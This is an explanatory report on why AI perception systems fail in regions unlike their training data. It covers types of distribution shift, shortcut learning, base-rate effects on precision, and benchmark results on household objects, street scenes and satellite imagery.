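# Training-data coverage and the failure of AI perception systems in unfamiliar regions

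## How perception systems depend on the places their data came from

A perception system is software that turns sensor data, such as photographs, video or radar images, into labels, detections or descriptions. Armies use perception systems to find vehicles in aerial images, and police forces use them to match faces or to flag unusual conduct on surveillance video. The system learns to distinguish a truck from a bus from examples, not from rules written by programmers. The places where people gathered those examples are its training region, and the place where people use the system is its deployment region. If the deployment region differs in appearance, objects or customs, the system can miss objects, mislabel them or misclassify what people are doing. It still returns an answer for every image, so users may not notice these errors.

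AI perception systems work very well under familiar conditions. In a fall 2024 lecture at MIT, Sara Beery described simple image categorisation as pretty much solved, apart from a few corner cases, but she counted data outside the training distribution among the biggest open challenges in machine learning.

### Learning from labelled examples

An image classifier gives one label to a whole picture. Its developers start with a set of images to which people have attached the correct labels. The classifier itself is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable parameters. It takes in an image and produces a score for each possible label. A formula, the loss, measures how far the scores are from the correct answer, and the training program adjusts the parameters slightly so that the loss falls. The program goes through the whole set in this way many times. With n training images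 x₁ to xₙ, their labels y₁ to yₙ and a classifier f, it is trying to make this average small:

(1/n) × [loss(f(x₁), y₁) + … + loss(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

Statisticians call this average the empirical risk. *Environment and Distribution Shift*, a chapter of the online textbook Dive into Deep Learning, contrasts it with the true risk, which is the expected loss over all the data the system could encounter. Developers cannot collect all of that data, so they minimise the average over their sample and hope that this also lowers the true risk.

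An object detector also locates things, drawing a box around each object of interest and labeling it, as the *Object detection* chapter of Deep Learning with Python explains. Its training images therefore come with boxes as well as names. *Spatial Reasoning in Foundation Models* (2025) notes that early detectors had a fixed list of categories and had to be retrained to add one. Newer "open-vocabulary" detectors learn from huge collections of images and accompanying text on the web, and a user can type in what to look for. They still learn from a sample, and the web has far more pictures of some places than of others.

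Behaviour recognition systems label what people are doing in video, or flag conduct as abnormal or threatening. *A Survey on Video Anomaly Detection via Deep Learning* (Alinezhad Noghre, Danesh Pazho and Tabkhi, 2025) describes several ways to train them. With full labels, annotators mark the normal and abnormal events. This gives high accuracy on known kinds of event, but labelling is slow and abnormal events are rare. Weak labels record only that a video contains something abnormal, so the training procedure has to work out which segments are abnormal. A third method uses only normal footage. The system learns to reconstruct ordinary video or predict what comes next, and it flags footage as abnormal when it does this badly. Such a system learns what is normal only from the places where its training footage was recorded.

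Developers usually test these systems on a random part of the labelled data that they set aside. Because the split is random, the training and test data come from the same distribution, meaning that each kind of image and label has the same probability of appearing in either set. The mathematical bounds on how well a system should do on new data also assume that the new data come from the training distribution. CS 182's *distribution shift* (2022), a set of university lecture slides, notes that almost all supervised learning methods make this assumption, and credits the researcher Zoubin Ghahramani with once calling it "the big lie of machine learning".

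An extreme case from Dive into Deep Learning shows why the assumption cannot simply be dropped. The pictures stay exactly the same, but every cat now counts as a dog and every dog as a cat. A previously perfect classifier would be wrong every time, and no number of unlabelled pictures would reveal the change. Any guarantee about how a system will perform in a new region therefore needs some further assumption about what has stayed the same there.

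### Coverage

Coverage is the extent to which the training data include the conditions, objects, people and behaviour found in the deployment region. Safety engineers approach it through the "operational design domain", a description of the conditions in which a system is supposed to work. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) uses the example of a traffic-sign detector in a car for the European market. A Chinese sign is outside the detector's domain, while a rare European sign is inside it but hardly covered if few training images show it. The detector may also fail on a sign because of the training settings its developers chose, which is a fault in the learning. These failures look alike on the road but need different remedies. For example, more images of the rare European sign would help the detector recognise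 that sign but not Chinese ones.

A large dataset can have poor coverage. In *GeoNet*, Kalluri, Xu and Chandraker (2023) collected photographs from the sharing site Flickr and found that they were heavily skewed towards the United States, with few from many poorer countries. Adding another million photographs from Flickr in the same proportions would do little to improve coverage of those countries.

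### Covariate, label and concept shift

Distribution shift is any difference between the statistics of the training data and those of the data a system receives in use. Let x be an input, such as an image or a video clip, and y its correct label. P(x) is the probability of receiving a given input, P(y) is the probability of a given label, and P(y given x) is the probability that a given label is correct for a given input.

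In covariate shift, the distribution of inputs, P(x), changes while the relationship between inputs and labels, P(y given x), stays the same. For example, an army might take a vehicle detector trained on pictures of green farmland and fly it over desert. The trucks are now the colour of sand and half covered in dust, but a person labelling the pictures would still call them trucks. A standard correction is to weight each training image by its probability in the new region divided by its probability in the old one, so that the images most typical of the new region count for more. Developers can estimate these weights from unlabelled local images. But Dive into Deep Learning points out that if a kind of scene occurs in the new region and had no chance of appearing in the training data, the division is by zero and the weight is infinite. Reweighting can therefore help only if the training data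 includes at least a few desert pictures.

Label shift is a change in the proportions of the categories, P(y), while the appearance of each category's members, P(x given y), stays the same. In security applications, this usually means that targets are rarer in use than in the training data. For example, a weapon detector may be trained on a set in which half the images show a weapon, then used at a border crossing where almost nobody carries one.

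The mix of land-cover types can differ a great deal between regions. In *BELDE* (2026), a land-cover dataset for Europe, the European training data is 35% tree cover, 28% grass and 2% built-up land, while one test region outside Europe has 59% tree cover and 8% built-up land. Every type of model did worse in that region than in Europe. The different mix can only be part of the reason, since forests and fields may also look different from one region to another.

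Concept shift is a change in P(y given x), so that the same input should get a different label. A man walking along a road with a rifle on his shoulder may signal an attack in one district but be an ordinary herdsman in the next. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2025) give a milder example in *Language-guided Open-world Video Anomaly Detection under Weak Supervision*. A pedestrian on the road counts as normal in crime datasets, but a motorway operator would want an alarm. They attribute such shifts to cultural differences, policy changes and the particular setting.

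Categories such as "suspicious" or "abnormal" are especially vulnerable to a change of place. According to *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025), concept shift can occur where classes depend on a frame of reference. What counts as suspicious always depends on one. The image may also lack the information needed to choose the right label. In the chair example from *Object Recognition*, an MIT textbook chapter, a camera can show that a surface is suitable for sitting on, but perhaps not that by convention people put things on it instead.

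One response is to give the system a local definition of what counts as abnormal along with the video. Liu and colleagues built a detector that takes this definition as text. If the label depends only on the video and the definition, the same video and definition have the same label everywhere. It is harder to establish whether detectors follow the text. *Rethinking Open-World Video Anomaly Detection* (2026) found that a detector can score well on tests with changing definitions even if its output hardly changes with the definition, because most of the footage it has to tell apart from the target is normal.

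Authors use these terms differently. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (2025) applies "concept shift" to the appearance of new categories, which Hodge and colleagues put under label shift, and other authors prefer "prior shift" or "prior probability shift" for a change in proportions. The shifts can also occur together. Kalluri and colleagues divide geographic shift into changes in background, object design and category frequency, and a system moved to another country may encounter all of these along with new local meanings. Distinguishing the shifts is still useful because they call for different remedies. Unlabelled local images can help with covariate shift, and a good estimate of local frequencies can help with label shift, but concept shift generally requires new labels from people who know the place.

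### Shortcuts

A detector trained in one desert may miss trucks in another, even when a person could spot them just as easily, because it was relying mainly on something other than the truck. It may have learned a shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no stable link to the thing being recognised. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) demonstrates this with a small network trained to tell stars from moons. In the training pictures, the stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. The network did well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but its performance fell to random guessing when the researchers moved the shapes to other positions. It had learned to classify the pictures by location, and nothing in the training data indicated that it should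 use shape instead.

Background works in the same way. Geirhos and colleagues describe classifiers that recognise cows on grass and fail on a cow at the beach. They also cite a system for detecting pneumonia that did well on X-rays from the hospitals in its training data and surprisingly badly on those from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital, for instance from a metal token visible on the scan, and hospitals differ in how many of their patients have pneumonia. The system was in effect recognising a place and guessing from the local rate of disease. (The much-repeated story of an army tank detector that learned to recognise shadows belongs to folklore, and Geirhos and colleagues refer to it as a legend.)

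A test set drawn at random from the same data does not expose a shortcut, because the test pictures contain it too. Adding more data of the same kind may not remove it. Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large and varied datasets usually contain many opportunities for shortcuts.

### Other causes of failure

Covariate, label and concept shift describe the form of a change but not its cause. The University of Pennsylvania's *distribution shift* lecture notes therefore treat changes over time, environment and group as a largely separate matter. A move to another region is one possible cause, and the others often accompany it.

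Demographic bias means that a system works worse for some groups of people than for others. It can occur within a single city, but it also becomes a regional problem when the groups poorly represented in the training data are the majority where the system is deployed.

A place can also change after the training data is collected, as when towns grow or armies buy new vehicles. In practice, the effects of time and place are easily confused. *WILDS* (2020), a collection of datasets for testing systems on data that differs from their training data, includes a satellite-image task with training images from before 2013 and test images from 2016 onwards. Systems are scored on their accuracy in the world region where they do worst, so a poor result can reflect the gap in years, the region or both.

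A new sensor can also disrupt a system that stays in the same place. Hodge and colleagues list blurred cameras and worn mountings separately from a change of operating domain, such as importing a car designed for American roads to Britain. Field data rarely separate the effects of sensor and location. In the *WILDS* images of wheat fields, each batch has its own combination of location, time and sensor, so a test on unseen countries also changes the time, the sensor or both.

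In a deliberate attack, someone alters the input to cause an error, as spammers do when they reword messages to get past a filter. Ordinary regional shift involves no such intent, but in a conflict, an opponent who knows that a detector was trained on few snow scenes can exploit that gap by moving in snow.

### Why a country is only a rough unit

Most datasets record place by country or continent, and researchers tend to report results the same way. But the features a camera captures, such as light, vegetation, buildings, vehicles and clothing, vary within countries and continue across borders. The desert of northern Chile, for example, looks more like southern Peru than like the forests of southern Chile. Crasto and Rolf (2025) argue more generally in *Latent Domain Modeling Improves Robustness to Geographic Shifts* that discrete labels such as continents miss both variation within regions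 and similarities between them.

The place a system depends on can be as small as a single camera's location. The wildlife photographs in *WILDS* come from automatic cameras, and illumination, camera angle, background, vegetation and the frequency of each animal all vary between cameras, so systems generalise poorly to new ones. Alinezhad Noghre and colleagues warn that a city with hundreds of street cameras might have to calibrate a behaviour detector for each one. For its poverty-mapping task, *WILDS* separates urban from rural areas as well as separating countries, and uses the worse of the urban and rural results.

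Researchers can also drop the labels and measure how different two places are. Zhang, Betti and colleagues (2026) did this in *OT on the Map* using optimal transport, which calculates the least effort needed to turn one distribution into another. The distances they calculated effectively predicted how hard it is to transfer a model between regions. Borders do matter for things the state decides, such as road signs, number plates, police uniforms and the law on carrying weapons.

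### Error rates when targets are rare

Four measures describe the mistakes of a system that looks for a target. Accuracy is the share of its decisions that are correct. Recall is the share of real targets that it finds. The false positive rate is the share of scenes without a target in which it raises an alarm. Precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

Recall and the false positive rate each look at one kind of scene, so they do not depend on how common targets are. Precision does. If r is recall, f the false positive rate and p the proportion of scenes that hold a target, then

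precision = rp / (rp + f(1 − p))

Take a detector with 95% recall and a 5% false positive rate, and give it 100,000 scenes in each of two regions.

| | 10% of scenes hold a target | 0.1% of scenes hold a target |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes with a target | 10,000 | 100 |
| Targets found | 9,500 | 95 |
| False alarms | 4,500 | 4,995 |
| Precision | 67.9% | 1.9% |
| Accuracy | 95% | 95% |

In the region with many targets, about two in three alarms are right, but where targets are rare, fewer than 2 in 100 are. The detector and the look of the targets are the same in both regions, and the drop is due entirely to label shift. Accuracy does not reveal this drop. In the second region, a device that never raised an alarm would be 99.9% accurate, which is higher than the detector's accuracy.

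Operators can raise the score required for an alarm, but the system will then miss more targets. Restoring 68% precision in the second region without losing recall would require cutting the false positive rate from 5% to about 0.045%, roughly a hundredfold. Operators cannot be sure that the scores show where to set the threshold, because calibration, the match between stated confidence and how often the system is right, may also fail in a new region.

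In real footage, abnormal events take up only a small part of a long recording, but about half the videos in two common test sets contain something abnormal. Liu and colleagues count 950 such videos out of 1,900 in UCF-Crime and 2,405 out of 4,754 in XD-Violence. Precision on these test sets therefore poorly predicts what share of alarms a guard will find to be real.

An analyst can estimate p without labelling any local images, because the overall alarm rate equals rp + f(1 − p). The detector above raises an alarm in 14% of scenes in the first region and in 5.09% in the second. The method is fragile when targets are rare. If the true false positive rate in the new region were 5.1% instead of 5%, the same 5.09% alarm rate would give a slightly negative value for p, and new terrain can easily change the false positive rate by more than that.

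## Everyday objects and street scenes in different countries

Homes everywhere contain soap, beds and something to cook on, so researchers can photograph the same kinds of object in many countries and compare how well a perception system recognises them. These comparisons are some of the most direct measurements of regional failure. Street scenes provide further evidence and help researchers distinguish between failing to detect a bus and detecting it but labelling it a car.

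### Where the training images come from

The early audits examined ImageNet and Open Images, two large collections of labelled web photographs. Shankar, Halpern and colleagues (2017) found in *No Classification Without Representation* that most of the photographs in both came from North America and Western Europe. Nair, Tokas and colleagues (2024) recount in *Classification Drives Geographic Bias in Street Scene Segmentation* that classifiers trained on these collections did badly on pictures of grooms, police officers and vendors from countries with few training images, such as Ethiopia and Pakistan.

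*Does Object Recognition Work for Everyone?* (DeVries, Misra and colleagues, 2019) mapped where the pictures in three popular datasets were taken, using Flickr's location data where it was available. Africa, India, China and South-East Asia had far fewer pictures than their populations would suggest, partly because dataset builders searched the web in English. When DeVries and colleagues searched Flickr for "wedding" in English and then in Hindi, the two sets of pictures looked quite different.

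The datasets behind more recent models are much larger and seldom record a picture's location. Basu, Bahl and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Images Come From?*, worked out locations from the English captions in three widely used collections of web images: Re-LAION, DataComp and CC12M. For each of 20 common subjects, such as houses, roads and kitchens, they drew up to a million captions per collection. A language model picked out any place names, a program looked up similar names in a geographical database, and the model then used those candidates to choose a country. This helps with names like Cambridge, which could be in Britain or the United States. A separate classifier discarded pictures that did not show the subject. On 5,000 captions the researchers labelled by hand, 91% of the method's country labels were right, and it found 93% of the labels it should have.

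The United States, Britain and Canada accounted for 48% of the images whose captions gave a location, while Africa had 3.8% and South America 1.8%. Countries with larger economies tended to have more images (a rank correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match). The shares also varied with the language of the captions, and South America's was 26.4% among the Spanish captions in Re-LAION.

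These shares describe fewer than half of the images, because 55% to 58% of the English captions contained no clue to a place. Captions for home interiors lacked a location most often. In Re-LAION, 83% of kitchen captions and 85% of living-room captions had no location, compared with 17% of hotel captions. Image counts are also only a rough guide to coverage. Norway has more images than Mexico in Re-LAION, but they are less varied and consist largely of mountains, scenic views and bridges.

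### Household objects by income and region

Dollar Street is a collection of pictures that photographers took in 264 homes across 54 countries. It lists each household's monthly income, adjusted for local prices. DeVries and colleagues used 20,455 of the pictures, covering 117 kinds of item. In February 2019 they ran these through commercial recognition services from Microsoft, Clarifai, Google, Amazon and IBM, and a sixth model trained on public data. Human annotators counted an answer as correct if any of a system's top five labels matched the item.

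Average accuracy was about 15 points higher for items in the United States than for items in Somalia or Burkina Faso. It was about 10% lower for items in homes with monthly incomes below $50 than in homes with monthly incomes above $3,500. (The paper's introduction mistakenly gives the poorer homes the lower error rate.) All six systems labelled a picture of soap in a Nepalese home as food.

Country and income are hard to separate in Dollar Street. When DeVries and colleagues repeated the test on 2,221 pictures from India alone, accuracy still tended to rise with income, so location was not the only cause. In a breakdown by Gustafson, Richards and colleagues (2023), in *Pinpointing Why Object Recognition Performance Degrades Across Income Levels and Geographies*, none of the European pictures come from low-income homes, while more than half of the African pictures do. Any difference in accuracy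 between Europe and Africa on Dollar Street is therefore partly due to household income.

Some labels also describe what an item is for. In poorer homes, items labeled "refrigerator" can be pots and pans that people use to keep things cool, and a system that answered "pot" would get no credit.

*GeoDE* (Ramaswamy, Lin and colleagues, 2023) introduced a more balanced collection. The researchers paid more than 4,500 people to photograph 40 kinds of object in six world regions, which gave them 61,940 pictures at $1.08 each. They then tested two models. The first, CLIP, is a vision-language model that learned to match 400 million web images with their captions, so it can pick the name that best fits a picture from a list the user provides. The second learned from about 38,000 ImageNet pictures of the same kinds of object. The last row of the table shows the result of replacing most of those ImageNet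 pictures with GeoDE ones while keeping the total the same.

| Accuracy on GeoDE (%) | Africa | East Asia | South-East Asia | West Asia | Latin America | Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 78.7 | 79.9 | 81.9 | 84.0 | 84.4 | 85.8 |
| ImageNet model | 62.7 | 63.3 | 67.3 | 69.4 | 68.6 | 69.9 |
| ImageNet and GeoDE model | 86.7 | 86.4 | 86.5 | 88.2 | 89.1 | 90.0 |

CLIP's accuracy was 78.7% in the region where it did worst, compared with an average of 82.8%. Income does not easily explain how the regions ranked. The East Asian pictures came mainly from China, Japan and South Korea, yet both of the original models did worse on them than on pictures from Latin America.

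The gaps for individual objects were much larger. CLIP recognised over 88% of fences in Europe but about 60% in Africa and South-East Asia, and 95% of stoves in Latin America but 67% in East Asia. To see how much of this could be chance, Ramaswamy and colleagues divided the pictures into six random groups 500 times. For 31 of the 40 objects, accuracy in at least one real region fell outside the range that chance would produce 95% of the time. With a stricter threshold that corrects for testing 40 objects at once, the number fell to 21.

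Training on GeoDE pictures raised accuracy by 20 points even in Europe, so part of the gain probably came from learning the style of the collection. But the difference between the best and worst regions also halved, from 7.2 points to 3.6. Accuracy on Dollar Street rose too, from 60% to 69% on the objects the two collections share.

### Why the same object is harder to recognise elsewhere

Gustafson and colleagues looked for the visual differences behind the errors. Annotators compared about 14,000 Dollar Street pictures with three typical pictures of the same kind of object and marked which of 16 factors, such as colour, pose or background, set each one apart. The researchers then calculated how much more common each factor was among a model's errors than in the whole collection:

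error ratio = (share of errors with the factor − share of all pictures with the factor) / share of all pictures with the factor

CLIP's accuracy dropped by 25.7% from high-income to low-income homes. Unusual texture was 88% more common among its errors, occlusion (where something blocks part of the object) was 76% more common, and objects that appeared smaller than usual were 73% more common. In low-income homes, the main factors were texture, occlusion and darker lighting. Annotators marked an unusual texture in 10.2% of pictures from those homes, compared with 2.0% from high-income ones. Image resolution explained almost none of the errors.

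These findings are associations, and the method is partly circular. The "typical" pictures were mostly those an existing classifier had recognised with the highest confidence, so a picture that differs from them may just be one that classifiers find hard. A second experiment gives better evidence that texture is a cause. Gustafson and colleagues compared a standard network with one trained to rely less on texture. On pictures with unusual textures from low-income homes, accuracy was 25.2% for the standard network and 29.3% for the other. Across the whole collection the improvement was only 0.8 percentage points, so texture can explain only some of the failures.

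Annotators disputed the labels of 18% of the pictures, and the researchers asked people from several countries about these. Annotators from a picture's own region rejected its label about as often as outsiders did (49% against 47%), so unfamiliar local names for things do not seem to be the main problem. Many of these labels are thus questionable anywhere, and some of the models' "errors" on them may be reasonable answers.

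The GeoDE contributors had instructions to photograph well-lit, unobstructed objects that filled at least a quarter of the frame, conditions that images from surveillance cameras and drones rarely meet. These instructions exclude much of the darkness, occlusion and small size that Gustafson and colleagues linked to errors, which may be one reason why regional gaps are smaller on GeoDE than on Dollar Street.

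The GeoNet dataset makes it possible to separate the effect of category frequency from that of appearance. Kalluri and colleagues write the probability of meeting an image x with label y as a product of three parts:

P(x, y) = P × P(object given y) × P(y)

A change in the background is context shift, a change in the object is design shift, and a change in P(y) is prior shift, also called label shift. The formula assumes that the background and the object vary independently once the label is known. This is a simplification, because old stoves tend to be found in old kitchens.

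Kalluri and colleagues trained standard networks on pictures from the United States and tested them on pictures from the United States and Asia. For 205 kinds of place, accuracy was 56.4% on the American pictures and 36.3% on the Asian ones. For 600 kinds of object, it was 56.4% and 37.0%. Networks trained on Asian pictures scored 49.6% for places and 60.4% for objects on the same Asian tests, which suggests that the drop was not simply due to the Asian pictures being harder. The Asian-trained object network used less than half as many training pictures as the American-trained one.

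They then evened out the number of pictures in each category, which removes most of the prior shift. The drop between the United States and Asia shrank from 20.1 to 12.9 points for places and from 19.4 to 15.4 for objects, so the different mix of categories accounts for roughly a third of the loss for places and a fifth for objects. These fractions are approximate because about a quarter of the categories had too few pictures to keep. Differences in context and design probably cause most of the rest. The network labelled one kitchen an art studio because it relied on the background, and it labelled an oil lamp a bouquet even though it focused on the lamp. Food, including bottled water and ice cream, had the smallest loss.

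### Whether better models narrow the gap

Kalluri and colleagues found that models fine-tuned on American pictures still fell short of locally trained ones, even when pre-trained on hundreds of millions or billions of images. In *Does Progress On Object Recognition Benchmarks Improve Real-World Generalization?*, Richards, Kirichenko and colleagues (2023) tested 98 models on both Dollar Street and GeoDE, from older networks to versions of CLIP trained on two billion image-text pairs. They measured geographic disparity as the largest difference in a model's accuracy between any two regions, which in practice meant Europe and Africa.

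Every model had a substantial accuracy gap between regions, ranging from 7 to 20 points for the CLIP models. The best CLIP model had a gap of 17.0 points on Dollar Street and 6.5 on GeoDE. Residual networks, an older design, had smaller average gaps of 14.5 and 5.0 points. For each extra point of accuracy on ImageNet, models gained about 1.4 points on the usual robustness tests, which include sketches and objects in odd positions, but only 0.5 on Dollar Street.

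As models improved, their accuracy on Dollar Street rose almost twice as fast for images from Europe as for images from Africa, and the gap between the two regions was more than three times as large for the best models as for the weakest. On GeoDE, better ImageNet scores predicted neither a larger nor a smaller gap.

The tripling of the gap is easy to misread, because a model that recognises very little anywhere cannot have a large gap. Suppose accuracy rises from 10% to 30% in Europe and from 5% to 15% in Africa. The gap triples from 5 to 15 percentage points, although accuracy in Europe is still twice that in Africa. Users in Africa would have a better system than before, but also good reason to distrust an accuracy figure measured in Europe.

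Scoring is another complication because ImageNet models can only answer with ImageNet's categories, which Richards and colleagues had to match to the Dollar Street labels. A picture of a home counted as correct only if the model answered "manufactured home", and a picture of medication only if it answered "medicine cabinet". A model could recognise a bottle of pills and still be marked wrong. This matching may lower scores more for poorer homes, since they are less likely to have a medicine cabinet. The CLIP models did not have this problem because they chose from the Dollar Street labels.

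Common techniques for making models more robust had little effect. AugMix, which trains a network on mixtures of altered copies of each picture, narrowed the gap by 1.9 points on GeoDE and 0.9 on Dollar Street. The other techniques mostly improved results slightly on one test and worsened them on the other. Neither larger models nor more training data reliably helped. DINOv2, a mid-sized model trained on automatically curated data, had the most encouraging result among the existing models, with a gap of only 2.5 points on GeoDE, but its gap on Dollar Street was still large.

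Retraining a small part of a model on more varied pictures worked much better. A network's earlier layers turn a picture into a list of numbers, called features, and its last layer turns these features into a score for each label. Richards and colleagues retrained only the last layer of an ImageNet-trained model on part of Dollar Street.

| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Dollar Street accuracy | 23.5% | 76.8% |
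| Dollar Street regional gap | 17.1 points | 5.5 points |
| GeoDE accuracy | 65.4% | 77.0% |
| GeoDE regional gap | 4.9 points | 1.6 points |

Much of the 53-point rise on Dollar Street probably comes from the labels, since the retrained layer could learn the collection's own categories instead of relying on the rough matching. The GeoDE results are more persuasive because the model was not trained on any GeoDE pictures. They suggest that the features already contained much of the information needed to recognise unfamiliar versions of an object, and that the last layer was using it poorly.

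### Finding an object and naming it

An object detector can miss a bus entirely, or find it and label it as something else. Nair and colleagues separated these two failures using models trained on Cityscapes, a set of street scenes from Germany and neighbouring countries. They tested the models on 10,547 street scenes from six continents.

The researchers scored the model by intersection over union, the area that the predicted and true outlines share divided by the total area they cover. It is 1 for a perfect outline and 0 for no overlap. If the model outlined a bus fairly well, with an overlap of 0.6, but labelled it a car, the score was 0. The researchers then merged easily confused categories, treating cars, buses and trucks as one group, motorcycles and bicycles as another, and pedestrians and riders as a third. The mislabelled bus now scored 0.6. The rise in the score shows how much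 of the failure was due to mislabelling.

The results below are for one of the strongest models, which uses a network called Swin-L.

| Average overlap | Europe, exact label | Europe, merged labels | Africa, exact label | Africa, merged labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bus | 0.43 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.52 |
| Truck | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.33 | 0.45 |
| Motorcycle | 0.46 | 0.46 | 0.24 | 0.34 |
| Rider | 0.46 | 0.55 | 0.29 | 0.43 |
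| Car | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Person | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.55 | 0.56 |

The gap between Europe and Africa for buses almost disappears when labels are merged. Minibuses are common in African cities and look like large European cars or vans, which a European annotator might well have labelled as cars. The model therefore learned a boundary between "car" and "bus" from its training data that does not suit African traffic. It similarly confused thin-wheeled motorcycles in Africa and Asia with bicycles.

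For this model, naming errors explain most of the regional variation only for buses, although Nair and colleagues conclude that these errors are the dominant source of regional differences. Merging removed 90% of the variation between continents in the bus scores, but only 47% for riders, 39% for motorcycles, 37% for trucks and 10% for bicycles. Most of the variation in those four categories had some other source, such as objects that the model missed or outlined badly.

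Cars and people showed little regional difference, with or without merging. However, detectors that estimate a car's three-dimensional size do lose accuracy when moved between Germany and the United States.

The African figures come from only 154 images containing 80 buses and 24 bicycles, with one image each from Uganda and Mozambique. The pattern also did not hold for every model. Before the labels were merged, Faster R-CNN, an older detector, scored slightly higher on African buses than on European ones, and merging the labels increased the differences between continents. The overlap measure also leaves out false alarms, because it is calculated from the best matching prediction for each real object.

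Nair and colleagues suggest using broader labels, such as "four-wheeler", when a system has to work in a new region without retraining. These labels would suit a system that counts traffic at a checkpoint, but they would be of little use to an army that needs to distinguish a truck carrying soldiers from a bus carrying civilians.

### Vision-language models in 2025 and 2026

Newer vision-language encoders, the components that turn images into features for many larger models, still show large accuracy gaps between rich and poor homes. *SigLIP 2*, a 2025 paper on a family of multilingual encoders, reports that the largest difference in Dollar Street accuracy between income levels is about 28 to 33 points for each model, depending on its size and the image resolution. The previous generation's gaps were less than two points wider at the same size and resolution.

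Data cleaning may help these gaps persist. Developers often use CLIP to discard web images that do not seem to match their captions. In *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models* (2025), this filtering reduced errors on Western-oriented classification tests in all five settings compared, but increased them on Dollar Street and on tests using GeoDE pictures. In the setting with the lowest Dollar Street error, filtering raised that error from 61.0% to 67.1%, while the error on the Western tests fell from 20.4% to 19.5%. A plausible explanation is that CLIP is worse at recognising objects from poorer regions, so it discards good pictures of them, and the model trained on the filtered data develops the same weakness.

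More recent evidence is consistent with this. *STAMP* (2026) presents a score for predicting how well a model will handle unfamiliar data, and tests it on 1,600 Dollar Street pictures. Models with better scores were more accurate on pictures from every income group, but the improvement was larger for high-income homes. The paper concludes that current improvements in model design are not closing the accuracy gap between income groups.

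*SigLIP 2* and *STAMP* report gaps between income groups, which only partly overlap with regions. All of these results also come from encoders and classifiers, whereas a chat model can use the rest of the scene to work out what an odd-looking object is for. A chat model may therefore give a better answer about a clay pot in a kitchen than the encoder results suggest, but only a regional recognition test on that model could show how often.

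Geolocation tests measure a different ability, working out where a picture was taken. A model may recognise every vehicle in a street without knowing the city, or identify the city from a shop sign while mislabelling the vehicles. In *Where on Earth?*, Qian, Chen and colleagues (2025) asked 13 vision-language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, to locate pictures. On the street-level questions, the models did up to 42.7% better with pictures from YouTube, which were mainly European and American, than with pictures from the Chinese site Bilibili. Pictures from one site may also be harder to locate for other reasons, so region is not the only possible cause.

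Image and video generation can look much more even across regions. In *Are Video Generation Models Geographically Fair?*, Liu and Zhang (2026) used OpenAI's Sora 2 to generate videos of 500 tourist attractions around the world and compared them with real photographs. Quality was fairly uniform across regions and levels of development, and depended only weakly on how famous the attraction was. But landmarks are unusually well photographed, and a model can generate them accurately without being able to recognise household objects, such as stoves, from the same area.

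Stable Diffusion v1.3, an older image generator, produced images that were much less varied than its training data. Basu and colleagues asked it for pictures of common subjects in different countries and found the results fairly realistic but very repetitive. Its Indian cars tended to be old and dilapidated, although the real pictures of Indian cars in the dataset were far more varied.

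## Unfamiliar landscapes in satellite, radar and camera images

A satellite image of a truck is mostly ground. The truck may be only a few dozen pixels long, and its surroundings vary by region. Systems that work from overhead images therefore train on far more landscape than target, and they can easily come to rely on the landscape. The clearest evidence comes from radar images of vehicles, because researchers have cut out the vehicles and measured how well a network performs without them.

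### What changes between regions

AI systems that analyze overhead images are sensitive to changes in the scenery, such as vegetation, soil, buildings and the layout of settlements, and in the recording conditions, such as the viewing angle, the height of the sun and the sensor. This finding comes from earlier work cited in *Space-scale Exploration of the Poor Reliability of Deep Learning Models* (2024), a study of systems that look for solar panels on roofs.

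Vegetation can hide parts of objects. A detector trained on images of open farmland has learned from complete outlines, so it may give a truck half hidden by a tree too low a score to report. Soil mainly affects contrast, so a pale roof that stands out against dark earth almost disappears against sand. Boulders or dry bushes the size of a car can also cause false alarms if the training images contained none.

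Overhead images show little of a building except its roof. A detector trained on tile and asphalt roofs may miss one made of thatch or mud, especially if the surrounding yard has the same colour and texture. The link between roof material and wealth can also vary by country. *WILDS* mentions earlier research that used thatched and metal roofs to distinguish poorer from richer households in Kenya and Uganda, and warns that metal roofs may indicate poverty in other countries. That would be concept shift, whereas most of the other changes described here are covariate shift.

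The spacing of buildings matters because many detectors treat heavily overlapping boxes as duplicates and discard all but one. In a dense settlement, this can remove a correct box around a neighbouring house. Seasons also change almost everything in an image, through snow, bare trees, harvested fields and longer shadows. Images taken worldwide in July show summer in France and winter in Argentina.

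Several features of an image usually change together when the location changes, so it is rarely possible to tell which one caused a drop in accuracy. *Diagnosing Aerial-View Object Detectors with Foundational Image Generative Models* (2026) notes that even modern aerial detectors lose accuracy when the geography changes, but that existing benchmarks cannot separate the reasons. The images in DOTAv2, a common aerial test set, are concentrated in certain places and periods, which creates strong statistical confounds.

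### Functional Map of the World

The Functional Map of the World contains more than a million satellite images from over 200 countries, taken between 2002 and 2018. In the *WILDS* version, a system must assign each image to one of 62 categories of building or land use. The researchers trained the baseline network, an older design called DenseNet, on 76,863 images from before 2013, covering all five world regions. They then tested it on older and newer images of places that were not in the training data.

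| Accuracy (%) | Asia | Europe | Africa | Americas | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Images from before 2013 | 58.9 | 58.4 | 69.1 | 61.4 | 69.9 |
| Images from 2016 onwards | 55.4 | 55.6 | 32.3 | 55.7 | 59.1 |

On the older images, the network was more accurate in Africa than in Europe, Asia or the Americas. On the newer ones, its accuracy in Africa fell by 37 points, while no other region lost more than 11. The gap therefore appeared only on the newer images, although people often cite the 32.3% as evidence of a difference between regions alone.

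The network did best in Oceania in both periods, even though Oceania had the fewest training images, so a shortage of images does not explain the result. *WILDS* suggests that buildings in Oceania may resemble those in regions with plenty of data, whereas African infrastructure may be more distinctive and may have changed more over those years.

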